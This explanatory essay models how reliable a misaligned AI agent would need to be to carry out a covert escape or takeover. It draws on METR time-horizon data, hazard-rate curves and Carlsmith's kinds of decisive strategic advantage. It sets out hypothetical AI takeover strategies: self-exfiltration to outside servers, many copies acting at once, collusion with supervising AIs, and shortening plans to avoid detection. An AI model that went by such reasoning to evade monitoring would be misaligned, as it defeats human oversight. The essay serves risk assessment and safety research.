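# How reliable a misaligned AI agent would have to be to cause a catastrophe

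## Attempts, visible failures and success rates

A misaligned agent is an AI system that acts over many steps towards goals its developers and users did not intend. In some accounts of how AI could cause a catastrophe, such an agent works secretly against the people who run it until it holds power that nobody can take back. In many of these accounts, a single error that people notice would stop it. How reliable would the agent have to be to succeed?

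AI agents might seek power because power helps with almost any goal. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) argues that agents much more intelligent than humans, if their objectives were problematic, would plausibly have incentives to seek power over humans as a means to those objectives. The idea of having only one try is usually applied to the developers. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky writes that they must get alignment (the match between an AI's goals and the intended ones) right on the "first critical try", the first time they run a dangerously intelligent system, because failure would kill everyone. A misaligned agent may also have only one try, because people who catch it can shut it down or retrain it. In a later essay, *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024), Carlsmith points out that people do still learn from failures short of extinction,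 for instance by catching an AI that is trying to take over.

An attempt here means the whole course of action by which a misaligned agent tries to escape human control or gain lasting power. Suppose an attempt takes 100 steps, such as obtaining a password, copying a file to an outside server, or renting a machine under a false name, and the agent must complete every step unnoticed. The number is invented, and a real attempt is unlikely to divide into equal steps, but the example makes the effect of small error rates easy to see.

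A silent failure is an error that nobody notices, after which the agent can try again. For example, the agent might get a server address wrong at step 40, causing a transfer to fail, and nobody reads the log. A visible failure is an error that people or monitoring systems notice and connect to the agent. The failed transfer would be visible if it set off an alarm and an engineer traced the alarm to the agent. If the engineer blamed a faulty disk instead, the failure would not count as visible, and the agent would remain undetected.

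A terminal failure is one after which the attempt cannot continue. In the 100-step example, every visible failure is terminal because the agent has to stay unnoticed to the end. In other cases, an attempt can survive a visible failure. For example, an escaped copy of an agent may keep running after people learn of it if they cannot find the server. A failure can also be terminal without being visible, for example if an agent deletes the only copy of a key it needs.

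### Success per step, success overall, and the chance of being noticed

An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time completes a 100-step attempt only about 37 percent of the time, if errors are independent and any error ends the attempt. Because the chances of success at each step multiply, the success rate for the whole attempt falls further below the rate per step with every step added.

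An agent's chance of success also depends on how often people notice its errors, which is separate from how often it makes them. Suppose the same agent still makes one error in every 100 steps on average, but people notice only one error in ten and the agent can simply repeat the step after each of the others. It now completes the attempt about 90 percent of the time because the monitoring has changed, even though its skill has not. A claim that an agent "needs 99.9 percent reliability" is therefore incomplete without an assumption about who is watching and how well.

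An agent's chance of being noticed has to be estimated separately from its chance of failing. An attempt can fail without anyone noticing, for example if the agent gets stuck partway through and gives up. It can also succeed and be noticed, if people notice only after the agent holds power they cannot take back. Even a step that goes exactly to plan can give the agent away, because a flawless transfer of a very large file may set off the same alarm as a clumsy one. So if a model fails at half of its long tasks, it does not follow that people would catch half of its takeover attempts.

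### Time horizons

Most of the evidence about long tasks consists of time horizons. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced this measure at METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human working time. The 50 percent time horizon, or T50, is the human working time at which the curve crosses 50 percent. T80 and T99 are the corresponding times for success rates of 80 and 99 percent.

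A T50 of two hours means that METR estimates the agent has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a human expert two hours. It does not mean that the agent can run for two hours unattended. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. The human expert in this comparison is new to the project, like a newly hired contractor, and someone who already knew the project would usually need less time.

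Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, explains that the time-horizon paper uses a 50 percent success rate because that level is the easiest to estimate robustly. This is a low standard even for ordinary work. One of the time-horizon paper's main authors noted, in a piece that METR published in January 2026, that some tasks need a success rate of 98 percent or more before they are worth automating. An agent that must avoid even one visible error would face at least as strict a requirement.

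*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists the values for successive models. GPT-3.5, which powered the original ChatGPT, managed tasks that took a human programmer about 30 seconds. GPT-4 reached four minutes in March 2023, GPT-5 about three hours in August 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 about 12 hours in February 2026. The Opus 4.6 figure is rough, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. METR has since published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a news account of these measurements, repeats a report in The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a human about a working week.

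The hazard rate is the chance that an agent fails in the next stretch of a task if it has not failed so far. Ord found that a constant rate, with the hundredth step as risky as the first, fitted METR's early data well. However, *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that one cannot tell from time-horizon curves alone whether the rate rises or falls within a task.

The doubling time is how long it takes for the time horizon of the best models to double. Kwa and colleagues measured 207 days for T50, while Faisal, again citing The Information, gives roughly 3.6 months for the latest data.

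### Why the requirement matters for estimates of risk

If an attempt succeeds only when the agent executes it almost perfectly, models good enough to start an attempt would appear well before models good enough to finish one. Attempts made in the meantime would mostly fail, and some of those failures would be visible. A failed or limited harmful act by an AI that alerts people before a catastrophe is called a warning shot. A high reliability requirement makes warning shots more likely and also delays the danger. If the requirement is low, the danger comes sooner, and the first serious attempt has a fair chance of succeeding.

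The delay depends on both the requirement and the pace of progress. If a stricter requirement means that the agent needs a time horizon eight times as long, the best models' time horizon must double three more times. That takes about 20 months at 207 days per doubling, and about 11 months at 3.6 months per doubling. Faster progress therefore shortens the period in which people could learn from early failures.

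All of this depends on agents making attempts while they are still likely to fail. A patient agent might hide its intentions until its odds were good, in which case a high reliability requirement would delay its attempt but produce few warnings. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Can the AI afford to wait?*, argues that waiting may be risky for a misaligned AI, and that this could lead less capable systems to make attempts than people would otherwise expect. If so, early failures could still provide warnings.

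How reliable an agent must be to cause a catastrophe also affects how reassuring it is to have seen no failed attempts. If an agent had to be nearly perfect to succeed and many misaligned agents were trying anyway, visible failures should accumulate, so their absence would be some evidence that few agents were trying. If a less reliable agent could succeed, or if monitoring were so poor that most failures went unnoticed, the absence of visible failures would be much weaker evidence.

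### Four kinds of decisive strategic advantage

An agent's room for error depends on the kind of catastrophe. A single covert seizure of power allows few visible errors, while many independent escapes allow more. Carlsmith's 2024 essay helps sort these cases by distinguishing four kinds of decisive strategic advantage, which is roughly the ability of a set of AIs to kill or disempower all humans if they try. The kinds differ in who has to act and over what period. Carlsmith mainly asks whether humanity can avoid ever putting AIs in such a position. He does not estimate how reliable an agent would have to be in each case, so the implications for reliability are inferred from his definitions.

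He connects the two subjects in a footnote. Any given attempt to take over succeeds with some probability, so whether an agent "can" take over is a matter of degree. Successive AI systems may therefore each be more likely to succeed than the last, with no single moment at which an AI gains the advantage.

An agent with a unilateral advantage could take over without the cooperation of any other AI agent. This case is closest to the 100-step example. Carlsmith counts copies as one agent if they work towards the same outcomes in the world and share a causal history, so "one agent" could mean thousands of copies working at once. The copies could divide the 100 steps among themselves and finish sooner, but there would be just as many steps at which someone might notice, and catching one copy would give people reason to suspect all the others. Such an agent could safely make visible errors only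 once it was so strong that being noticed no longer mattered. Carlsmith thinks people should work to keep the rest of the world powerful enough that no single system ever becomes that strong.

A set of agents has a coordination advantage if they would succeed by acting together and are able to do so. More can go wrong when more agents take part. They have to communicate, perhaps through channels that people do not monitor, and Carlsmith notes that they may have no such channels. An agent asked to join might also refuse and report the one that asked. But Carlsmith expects that people may need powerful AI agents to supervise other powerful AI agents, and if the supervisors are part of the conspiracy, people will not see errors that the supervisors would otherwise have reported. Whether coordination raises or lowers the reliability that each agent needs probably depends on how much of the monitoring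 is independent of the agents.

Agents have a short-term correlation advantage if humans would lose power whenever some set of those agents all sought power within a relatively short time, even without coordinating. A war or a natural disaster might prompt them all to act at once. People could notice every one of these agents and still lack the capacity to respond to them all. Carlsmith suggests that seeing one agent seek power could lead others to do the same, partly because their own position would deteriorate if people caught and corrected the first.

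The long-term correlation advantage works the same way over a longer period, and it leaves the most room for individual failure. In Carlsmith's example, Agent A copies itself out of an AI laboratory and replicates on server farms in one country. Some time later, Agent B does something similar in another country, perhaps without knowing Agent A exists. If this happens often enough, and people cannot adequately notice, contain and correct it, humans could end up disempowered.

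METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task. Similarly, a unilateral takeover resembles one long task, which an error anywhere can spoil, while independent escapes resemble a shorter task that many agents try. Each additional attempt raises the chance that at least one agent escapes. If each escape had only a 1 percent chance of success, 100 independent attempts would have a 63 percent chance of producing at least one.

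That figure overstates the agents' chances, however, because one escaped agent is far from disempowering humanity, and the escapes would soon stop being independent if people tightened security after each one they noticed. Carlsmith points out that if Agent B acts six months after Agent A, people have had longer to deal with Agent A and regain full control than if only a few days separate the two. Uncoordinated agents need escapes to happen faster than people correct them, so an agent can make visible errors as long as people are slow to act on them.

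Some routes to disaster don't involve an AI attempting to cause one. A reader commenting on Carlsmith's essay objects that humans could lose meaningful control without any AI, or group of AIs, gaining a decisive advantage, because growing AI capability selects against human control. In that case, there would be no chain of secret steps for an error to break. Greater reliability would still matter, because people hand over more decisions to systems that seldom fail.

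## The arithmetic of an attempt that one visible failure can end

In the 100-step example, an agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time finishes about 37 percent of the time. Elementary probability gives the per-step reliability it would need to finish nine times in ten. That requirement changes a great deal if the agent can repair its errors, try again after a failure nobody notices, or act through many copies. Real agents and observers also break the assumptions behind these calculations, sometimes in the agent's favour and sometimes against it.

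### When every error is terminal

Suppose an attempt has n steps, the agent gets each one right with probability p, and any error ends the attempt. If errors are independent, so that a mistake at one step does not change the chance of a mistake at another, the agent completes the attempt with probability pⁿ. To complete 100 steps half the time, it must get each step right 99.31 percent of the time. It needs 99.89 percent per step to finish nine times in ten, and 99.99 percent to finish 99 times in 100.

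Although these percentages are close, they correspond to about one error in 145 steps, one in 950 and one in 9,950. However many steps the attempt takes, the agent can average only about 0.7 errors in total for an even chance of success, 0.1 for a 90 percent chance and 0.01 for a 99 percent chance. If the attempt takes 1,000 steps instead of 100, the agent must make a tenth as many errors per step to keep the same odds.

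Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve the same equation for the number of steps. An agent can take ln(s)/ln(p) steps before its chance of an error-free run falls below s, where ln is the natural logarithm. They assume that accuracy per step is constant and independent, and that the model never corrects itself. Rounded down to whole steps, the formula gives these lengths:

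| Success per step | Steps at a 50% chance | Steps at a 90% chance | Steps at a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 68 | 10 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 692 | 105 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 1,053 | 100 |

Sinha and colleagues conclude that short tests can give an illusion of slowing progress. If an agent's accuracy on each step rises from 99 to 99.9 percent, the longest task it has an even chance of completing without an error grows from 68 steps to 692. People who tested a misaligned agent only on single steps would see hardly any change, even though it could now complete attempts about ten times as long with the same odds.

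The number of steps in an attempt depends partly on how it is divided. Copying a file can count as one step with 99 percent reliability, or as two steps (opening a connection, then sending the data) with about 99.5 percent reliability each. A figure for reliability per step therefore means little unless the reader knows how large the steps are. Ord's constant-hazard model avoids this problem by measuring tasks by the time a person would need to do them.

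### When the agent can recover

Many errors in ordinary work do not end the attempt. Let e be the chance of an error at each step, and r the share of errors after which the attempt can continue. Each step then has an e(1 − r) chance of ending the attempt, and the agent completes n steps with probability (1 − e(1 − r))ⁿ. With a 1 percent error rate over 100 steps, the agent succeeds 37 percent of the time if every error ends the attempt, 90 percent if it recovers from nine errors in ten, and 99 percent if it recovers from 99 in 100.

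Recovery can make up for poor reliability. An agent that errs once in a thousand steps and never recovers has about a 90 percent chance of completing 100 steps. So does an agent that errs on one step in ten on average and recovers 99 percent of the time. On a test that counted only mistakes, the second agent would seem too clumsy to be dangerous.

The recovered share r depends on the observers as well as on the agent's skill. To recover from a silent failure, the agent must notice and repair its own error (task recovery). After a visible failure, it must be able to carry on even though people know something is wrong (exposure recovery). If people notice one error in ten and always stop the attempt when they do, as in the earlier example, r cannot exceed 90 percent, however skilled the agent is at repairs. If the agent repairs only 95 percent of its silent errors, r drops to 85.5 percent,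 and its chance of completing 100 steps at a 1 percent error rate falls from 90 to 86 percent.

The formula also treats recovery as instant. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a model in which recovery takes time. A run is clean, contaminated (it contains an error that is not yet fatal) or permanently failed. In an example with invented numbers, a clean run has a 3 percent chance per step of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5 percent chance per step of failing permanently. If contaminated runs never recover, about 10 percent of all runs survive 100 steps. If contaminated runs have a 25 percent chance per step of recovering, about 60 percent of all runs do.

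In this model, repair has a 25 percent chance and irreversible failure a 5 percent chance, so repair comes first five times in six and r is 83 percent. Putting that into the simpler formula gives a terminal failure rate of half a percent per step and a 61 percent chance of completing 100 steps without terminal failure, close to the full model's result. Wang and colleagues note that "a sent message stays sent", so some actions cannot be repaired at all.

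### When the agent can try again

Now suppose that success depends on something the agent can try repeatedly, such as copying its own files to an outside server. On each try, it succeeds with probability s, and people catch it and end the attempt with probability c. Otherwise it fails unnoticed and tries again. It succeeds on the first try with probability s, on the second with probability (1 − s − c)s, on the third with probability (1 − s − c)²s, and so on. These probabilities sum to s/(s + c), the agent's overall chance of success.

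If an agent keeps trying until it succeeds or is caught, its overall chance of success depends only on the ratio of s, its chance of succeeding on each try, to c, its chance of failing visibly. Silent failures don't affect the result, because the agent can try again after them. If s is 1 percent and c is 0.1 percent, the agent eventually succeeds with probability 91 percent. An agent that is fifty times as likely to succeed on each try, but is caught whenever it fails, has only a 50 percent chance overall, because it never gets a second try.

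An agent in this position needs stealth more than skill. To have a 90 percent chance of succeeding before it gets caught, it must be nine times as likely to succeed on a try as to get caught, whatever the absolute probabilities. But an agent with a low success rate takes longer. If each try has a 1 percent chance of succeeding and a 0.1 percent chance of getting the agent caught, it needs about 91 tries on average before one or the other happens. Its chance of having succeeded is about 10 percent after 10 tries and 61 percent after 100. If people replace the model every few weeks, or if each try uses up a rare opportunity, the agent may run out of tries before it succeeds.

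The formula also requires the same chance of success on every try, but an agent might be repeating a plan that can never work. Suppose there is an even chance that the plan is hopeless, and that otherwise each try succeeds 2 percent of the time. The average s is still 1 percent, but the agent's overall chance of success falls from 91 percent to 48 percent, because an agent with a hopeless plan keeps trying until people catch it.

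Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found a similar effect when language models tried each of 128 mathematics problems many times. On any single problem, the chance that every try failed shrank exponentially with the number of tries, as expected if tries are independent. Across the whole set, improvement followed a power law, which is much slower, because the models had almost no chance of solving a few of the problems. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives the same power-law improvement for any set of tasks with enough very hard ones.

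AI agents show the same pattern on longer work. In *APIFlow-Bench*, Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) ran 19 models five times on each of 467 tasks that involve calling web services, some in chains of up to 20 subtasks. The weakest model passed 68.5 percent of its runs. Five independent tries at that rate would succeed at least once 99.7 percent of the time, yet no model passed more than 92.3 percent of the tasks even once. Part of the shortfall comes from 18 tasks that no model passed in any of its five runs. It is unclear whether those tasks were too hard or had misleading instructions.

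### When many copies try

Instead of trying 100 times in turn, an agent could have 100 copies of itself try once each. If each copy independently has a 1 percent chance of escaping, the chance that at least one escapes is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, which is the 63 percent given earlier. The calculation is the same as for the 100-step attempt with success and failure exchanged, because one success is enough here, whereas one error ruins that attempt.

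Copies of one model are unlikely to succeed or fail independently, because they have the same knowledge and blind spots. If one copy misunderstands how an alarm works, the others probably do too. Suppose all the copies share a plan that has a 10 percent chance of being sound. If the plan is sound, each copy independently has a 10 percent chance of success, and if it isn't, they all fail. Each copy then has a 1 percent chance overall, but the chance that at least one of 100 copies succeeds is about 10 percent, compared with 63 percent if they were fully independent. If the copies always succeeded or failed together, 100 of them would have the same 1 percent chance as one.

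Nuclear engineers have to allow for the same problem in backup equipment. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission groups components with a similar function, manufacturer, maintenance or environment, because a single cause may well disable the whole group.

Repeated runs of the same model tend to fail together. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 79.7 percent of the problems. The tasks were short and single-answer, and the models ran at a setting that allows little randomness, so the figure may overstate how similar long runs would be.

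Agents also tend to fail repeatedly on the same tasks. *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (2026) reports on 144 situations that were each run twice. The agents failed both times in 49 of them and only once in 10. If the runs were independent, the same overall failure rates would produce about 20 double failures. In *AeroCopilotBench* (2026), a test of aircraft emergency procedures, models failed between 56 and 88 percent of their failed items again in at least one of two other runs. Some of those items may simply be hard, but that makes no difference to a group of copies, since a step that is hard for one copy is hard for all of them.

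Stronger models may gain even less from running many copies. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran two models 64 times on each question of an agent benchmark. They measured the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between questions rather than chance between runs. A value of 1 would mean that a model always passes or always fails a given question. On the hardest questions, the correlation was 0.30 for GPT-4o and 0.63 for GPT-5, and GPT-5's was also higher on the easier ones. An agent could give its copies different plans to make their results less alike, but the same model would have devised all the plans.

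Copies can also expose each other. Suppose each of 100 copies has a 1 percent chance of success (s) and a 5 percent chance of getting caught (c), that they act one after another, and that people shut down all of them as soon as they catch one. The chance that a copy succeeds before any is caught is again s/(s + c), or 17 percent. If all 100 act within the same minute, people may not have time to respond, and the chance returns to 63 percent for independent copies. That assumes the agent needs only one lasting success. If the plan requires every copy to stay hidden, even a 1 percent risk of discovery for each leaves only a 37 percent chance that all 100 do.

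### When errors cluster

Shared causes of failure make many copies less useful, but they can help an agent that has to complete a long chain of steps. PTC's *Product Rule*, a page from an engineering software manual, explains why, using two components of reliability R that always fail together and so behave like a single component. A system that needs both to work has reliability R, which is higher than the R² it would have if they failed independently. A system that needs only one also has reliability R, but this is lower than the 2R − R² it would have if they failed independently. At R = 0.9, failing together raises the chance that both work from 81 to 90 percent and lowers the chance that at least one works from 99 to 90 percent.

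Suppose an agent must complete 100 steps without an error. It errs at 0.1 percent of steps in nine environments out of ten, and at 9.1 percent of steps in the remaining one, which it does not understand. Its average error rate is 1 percent. An agent with that error rate in every environment would finish 37 percent of its attempts, but this one finishes 81 percent, because most of its errors fall in attempts that would have failed anyway. An average error rate alone can therefore make a misaligned agent look less dangerous than it is.

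Wan and colleagues tested the independence assumption. They measured how often each model passed 20 subtasks one at a time, multiplied the rates, and compared the product with how often the model passed the whole chain. The prediction was almost exact for chains of two subtasks, but for chains of 20 the predicted pass rate was 41.4 percent and the actual rate was 74.4 percent. Part of the gap comes from the grading, which did not check every intermediate result in a chain. Wan and colleagues think the rest arises because a model that copes with the early parts of an environment tends to cope with the later parts in the same run.

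Errors can also cause further errors, which lowers the agent's chance of success. Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running sum over many turns and inserted wrong answers into the earlier turns at a chosen rate. The more wrong answers a model saw in its own history, the less accurate it was at the hundredth turn. Models that reasoned at length before answering did not show this effect, so it may matter less for newer agents. But a mistake can also damage the work that later steps build on. *Benchmarking the Residual* (2026) cites a comparison on 304 software issues arranged in chains. Agents fixed 58.9 percent of the bugs when they started each one from correct code, and 36.5 percent when they had to build on their own earlier changes.

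*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that agents' accuracy per step on long tasks fell from 0.58 in the first third of a run to 0.44 in the last. A rising error rate mainly misleads people who extrapolate from short tests. If an agent's error rate climbs steadily from 0.5 percent at the first step to 1.5 percent at the hundredth, it finishes 37 percent of the time, the same as at a constant 1 percent. Someone extrapolating from its first few steps would predict 61 percent.

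The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". According to the survey, long runs tend to go either well or badly wrong, and researchers cannot yet predict which. People are likely to notice a covert attempt that goes badly wrong, because it produces many errors close together.

### When observers learn

Both the recovery formula and the repeated-try formula assume that observers don't remember earlier failures. Real observers keep logs, and a second failure can make them reconsider one that had seemed harmless. An agent with a 1 percent chance of success per try has a 91 percent chance of eventual success if its chance of getting caught stays at 0.1 percent per try. If its chance of getting caught starts at 0.1 percent and rises by 0.1 percentage points with each try, its chance of eventual success falls to about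 31 percent. If the agent also learns from its failures, so that its chance of success per try rises by the same amount, its chance of eventual success is about 61 percent.

Long attempts are also harder than short ones suggest, because people remember earlier errors. Suppose no single error gives the agent away, but people put the clues together at the third. With a 1 percent chance of error at each step, the agent gets through 100 steps with no more than two errors 92 percent of the time. It gets through 300 steps only 42 percent of the time, because the errors from the first 100 still count against it. If the count started again every 100 steps, the figure would be 78 percent.

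### When the agent can choose its plan

Real steps differ in difficulty, and a few of them may account for almost all the risk of failure. Suppose that 90 of the 100 steps are routine and the agent succeeds at each 99.99 percent of the time, but it succeeds at each of the other ten only 95 percent of the time. It would then complete all 100 steps 59 percent of the time. Perfecting the 90 routine steps would raise that only to 60 percent, while a plan that avoided five of the hard ones would raise it to 77 percent.

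Shortening a plan can improve an agent's chance of success as much as a large gain in reliability. At 99 percent reliability per step, an agent has about a 90 percent chance of completing a ten-step plan. A 100-step plan would require 99.9 percent per step for the same chance. Agents in ordinary tests already find shorter routes than the task's designers laid out. In the chains of 20 subtasks that Wan and colleagues built, half of the successful runs needed 14 calls or fewer. A misaligned agent could look for similar shortcuts, and could practise some steps where failure leaves no trace.

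To benefit, the agent would have to know which steps are risky. A shortcut might set off an alarm the agent doesn't know about, and it could not safely find out by trying. People can also make the plan longer by adding checks. Ten independent checks, each of which the agent passes 95 percent of the time, would cut its chance of success by about 40 percent, whatever it was before.

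## From a 50 percent success rate to 99 percent

An agent that cannot risk a visible failure may need 99 percent reliability, but nobody has measured T99 for any model. To estimate it, researchers fit a curve to METR's results, as they do for T50, and read off the task length at which the curve crosses 99 percent. For an agent with a T50 of 12 hours, three reasonable curves give a T99 of about 10 minutes, 3.6 minutes and 37 seconds.

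### Three curves with the same T50

The simplest curve is exponential. It follows from a constant hazard rate, which Ord proposed for AI agents in 2025. If an agent has an even chance of getting through 12 hours of human work, it has a 25 percent chance of getting through 24, because it must also survive the second 12. T50 is then a half-life, like that of a radioactive atom. The chance of completing a task of length t is 0.5^(t/T50), and the time horizon for a success rate p is

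T_p = T50 × ln(p) / ln(0.5)

This makes T80 about a third of T50, T90 about a seventh and T99 about a seventieth. Each further nine of reliability, such as going from 99 to 99.9 percent, divides the time horizon by about ten. Ord could check only the ratio of T80 to T50. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a T50 of 59 minutes and a T80 of 15 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter instead of a third. He considered the difference within the margin of error.

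The Weibull curve, which engineers use to study how parts wear out, lets the hazard rate change as a task goes on. It adds one number, the shape k, so that the chance of success becomes 0.5^((t/T50)^k) and the time horizon is

T_p = T50 × (ln(p) / ln(0.5))^(1/k)

If k is 1, this is the exponential curve again. If k is below 1, the hazard falls over time, so an agent that has survived the early part of a task is less likely to fail in the next hour than it was in the first. If k is above 1, the hazard rises. Gus Hamilton fitted this curve to METR's results in January 2026 and, according to Zhao, found a k between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for the humans who did the tasks.

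METR itself uses a log-logistic curve. The idea comes from item response theory, the statistics of exams, in which a student's chance of answering a question depends on the gap between the student's ability and the question's difficulty. METR takes the logarithm of human working time as the measure of difficulty. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average slope of roughly 0.6 in log-odds per doubling of task length, which means that each doubling divides the odds of success by about 1.8. The time horizon is

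T_p = T50 / 2^(ln(p/(1 − p)) / 0.6)

At T50 the odds are even. At T99 they are 99 to 1, and reaching them takes almost eight halvings of the task length, so T99 is about one two-hundredth of T50. For an agent with a T50 of 12 hours, the curves give these time horizons:

| Curve | T80 | T90 | T99 | T99.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 3 h 52 min | 1 h 49 min | 10 min | 1 min |
| Log-logistic, slope 0.6 | 2 h 25 min | 57 min | 3.6 min | 15 s |
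| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 1 h 49 min | 31 min | 37 s | 0.8 s |

At a success rate of 80 percent, the longest estimate is about twice the shortest. At 99 percent it is 17 times the shortest, and at 99.9 percent nearly 80 times. Estimates of how capable an agent would have to be also differ. To have a 99 percent chance of succeeding at an attempt that would take a human 12 hours, an agent would need a T50 of about 830 hours on the exponential curve, 2,400 on the log-logistic and 14,000 on the Weibull. At METR's rate of 167 working hours a month, these are equivalent to five months, more than a year and seven years of human work, respectively.

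The choice of k matters as much as the choice of curve. With k at 0.9, the upper end of Hamilton's range for leading models, T99 is 6.5 minutes instead of 37 seconds. With k at 0.37, the value for humans, a T50 of 12 hours would imply a T99 of half a second, which is absurd for skilled professionals. The human data are a poor guide because METR's human testers often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. But the result also shows that a curve that fits well around 50 percent can be badly wrong when extended to tasks thousands of times shorter.

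For tasks longer than T50, the exponential curve predicts the lowest success rate of the three. If an attempt would take a human 48 hours, an agent with a T50 of 12 hours has a 6 percent chance of success on the exponential curve, 20 percent on the Weibull and 23 percent on the log-logistic. A misaligned agent willing to accept poor odds could therefore be more dangerous than the exponential curve suggests, even though an agent that insists on a 99 percent chance would have to wait longer for its T50 to grow.

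### Ord's revision

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord gave up his earlier hypothesis because Hamilton had found k to be significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. He now thinks that agents do better on tasks longer than T50 than his constant rate implied, and worse on shorter ones, so their T99 is probably shorter than a seventieth of T50. He also noted that k had changed little as models improved.

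Hamilton found that the Weibull and log-logistic curves fit METR's data about equally well, though the log-logistic fits slightly better. Ord leans slightly towards the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before considering the data. He puts the Weibull's 99 percent horizon at a twentieth of the log-logistic's, and concludes that horizons at that success rate are "deeply uncertain".

The gap between the two curves is not always a factor of 20. With the round values in the table, it is about a factor of six. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), a note by the statistician Alexander Barry, describes fits of both curves to Claude Opus 4.6, whose T50 METR puts at just under 12 hours. The two fits imply nearly the same T80, about 70 minutes. Extended to 99 percent, the log-logistic gives about 19 seconds and the Weibull about 8, which differ by less than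 a factor of three.

Both figures are far below the 3.6 minutes in the table, because the log-logistic curve for Opus 4.6 has a slope of only about 0.4. So changing the slope of METR's curve can alter T99 more than switching from one curve to the other. Barry also tested how well each method predicted a model's results on groups of tasks that he left out of the fit. Weibull and log-logistic curves did similarly well, and a log-logistic curve with the same slope for every model did best. For Opus 4.6, that version implies a T99 of about two minutes.

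### How a mix of tasks can imitate a falling hazard

Even if k is below 1, agents may not become less likely to fail as they work through a task. METR's curve compares success rates on tasks of different lengths, and it does not show when an agent fails within a task. A k below 1 could instead result from some tasks being harder than others of the same length.

Suppose half of all tasks are easy for an agent, with a 1 percent chance of failure per hour of human work, and half are hard, with a 20 percent chance. Neither rate changes within a task. The agent completes about 90 percent of one-hour tasks, 51 percent of ten-hour tasks and 49 percent of 11-hour tasks. Someone who saw only these totals and treated the longer tasks as continuations of the shorter ones would calculate a failure rate of 10.5 percent in the first hour and 3 percent in the eleventh. The rate seems to fall because the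 agent has failed most of the hard tasks before the eleventh hour, so about 90 percent of the remaining tasks are easy.

Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper. He also noticed that the human success rate fell more slowly with task length than a constant hazard would predict. Humans completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. A constant hazard would then imply a success rate of about 6 percent at 12 hours, but they completed more than 20 percent. He suggested that people might be better at correcting their mistakes, or that the graph might mix people of different ability.

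Zhao proves that a mix of tasks, each with a constant hazard, can produce any Weibull curve with k at or below 1. It can also produce any log-logistic curve on which T80 is at most a quarter of T50. METR's average curve meets this condition, since Kwa and colleagues found that T80 is roughly a fifth of T50. A mix of tasks in which the hazard rises could produce the same curves. Hamilton's values of k therefore describe how success varies across METR's tasks, and Ord's conclusion about what happens within a task does not follow from them.

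Repeated runs of the same task can show whether the hazard changes during a task. Suppose each task has its own constant hazard, runs are independent, and one-hour and two-hour tasks have the same mix of difficulties. Two runs of a one-hour task should then both succeed as often as a single run of a two-hour task. If the hazard falls during a task, the single task that matches two one-hour runs should be longer than two hours, and if the hazard rises, it should be shorter. In the newer of METR's two public data sets, Zhao's median estimate across 20 models corresponds to a matching task of about 1.6 hours, which suggests that the hazard rises.

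That result is fragile. When Zhao used only tasks that a human had completed under timed conditions, the median moved to about 1.7 hours, and none of the ten leading models showed a statistically clear rise, whereas nine did in the main analysis. The estimates also depend on assumptions that cannot be checked against the data, such as that a shared problem like a server fault does not make runs of the same task fail together. And an apparent rise might only mean that difficulty for an AI grows faster than human working time. But Zhao found no model with a clear fall, so the repeated runs do not support Ord's revised view.

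Both explanations give the same odds of success on a single try at a randomly chosen task. Which one is right matters if an agent can try again, since retries help little on a task that is hard for it, or if it can choose its task. In the invented example, T99 is about 5 minutes over all tasks, but an hour on the easy ones and under 3 minutes on the hard ones. A misaligned agent that could identify the easy tasks and build its plan from them would be much more reliable than its overall T99 suggested.

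### Are METR's 80 percent horizons ten times too long?

Differences in difficulty also affect T80. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (February 2026), Jonas Moss argues that METR's 80 percent horizons are about ten times too long because METR treats all tasks of the same length as equally hard. He reanalysed the data with a Bayesian item response theory model, which estimates each AI's ability, each task's difficulty, and how well each task separates strong AIs from weak ones. Longer tasks are harder on average, but the model allows a task to be easier or harder than average for its length.

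Tasks of the same length varied widely in difficulty. A task one standard deviation harder than usual for its length is as hard as an average task 4.7 times as long. A one-hour task two standard deviations harder than usual is as hard as an average task that takes more than 20 hours.

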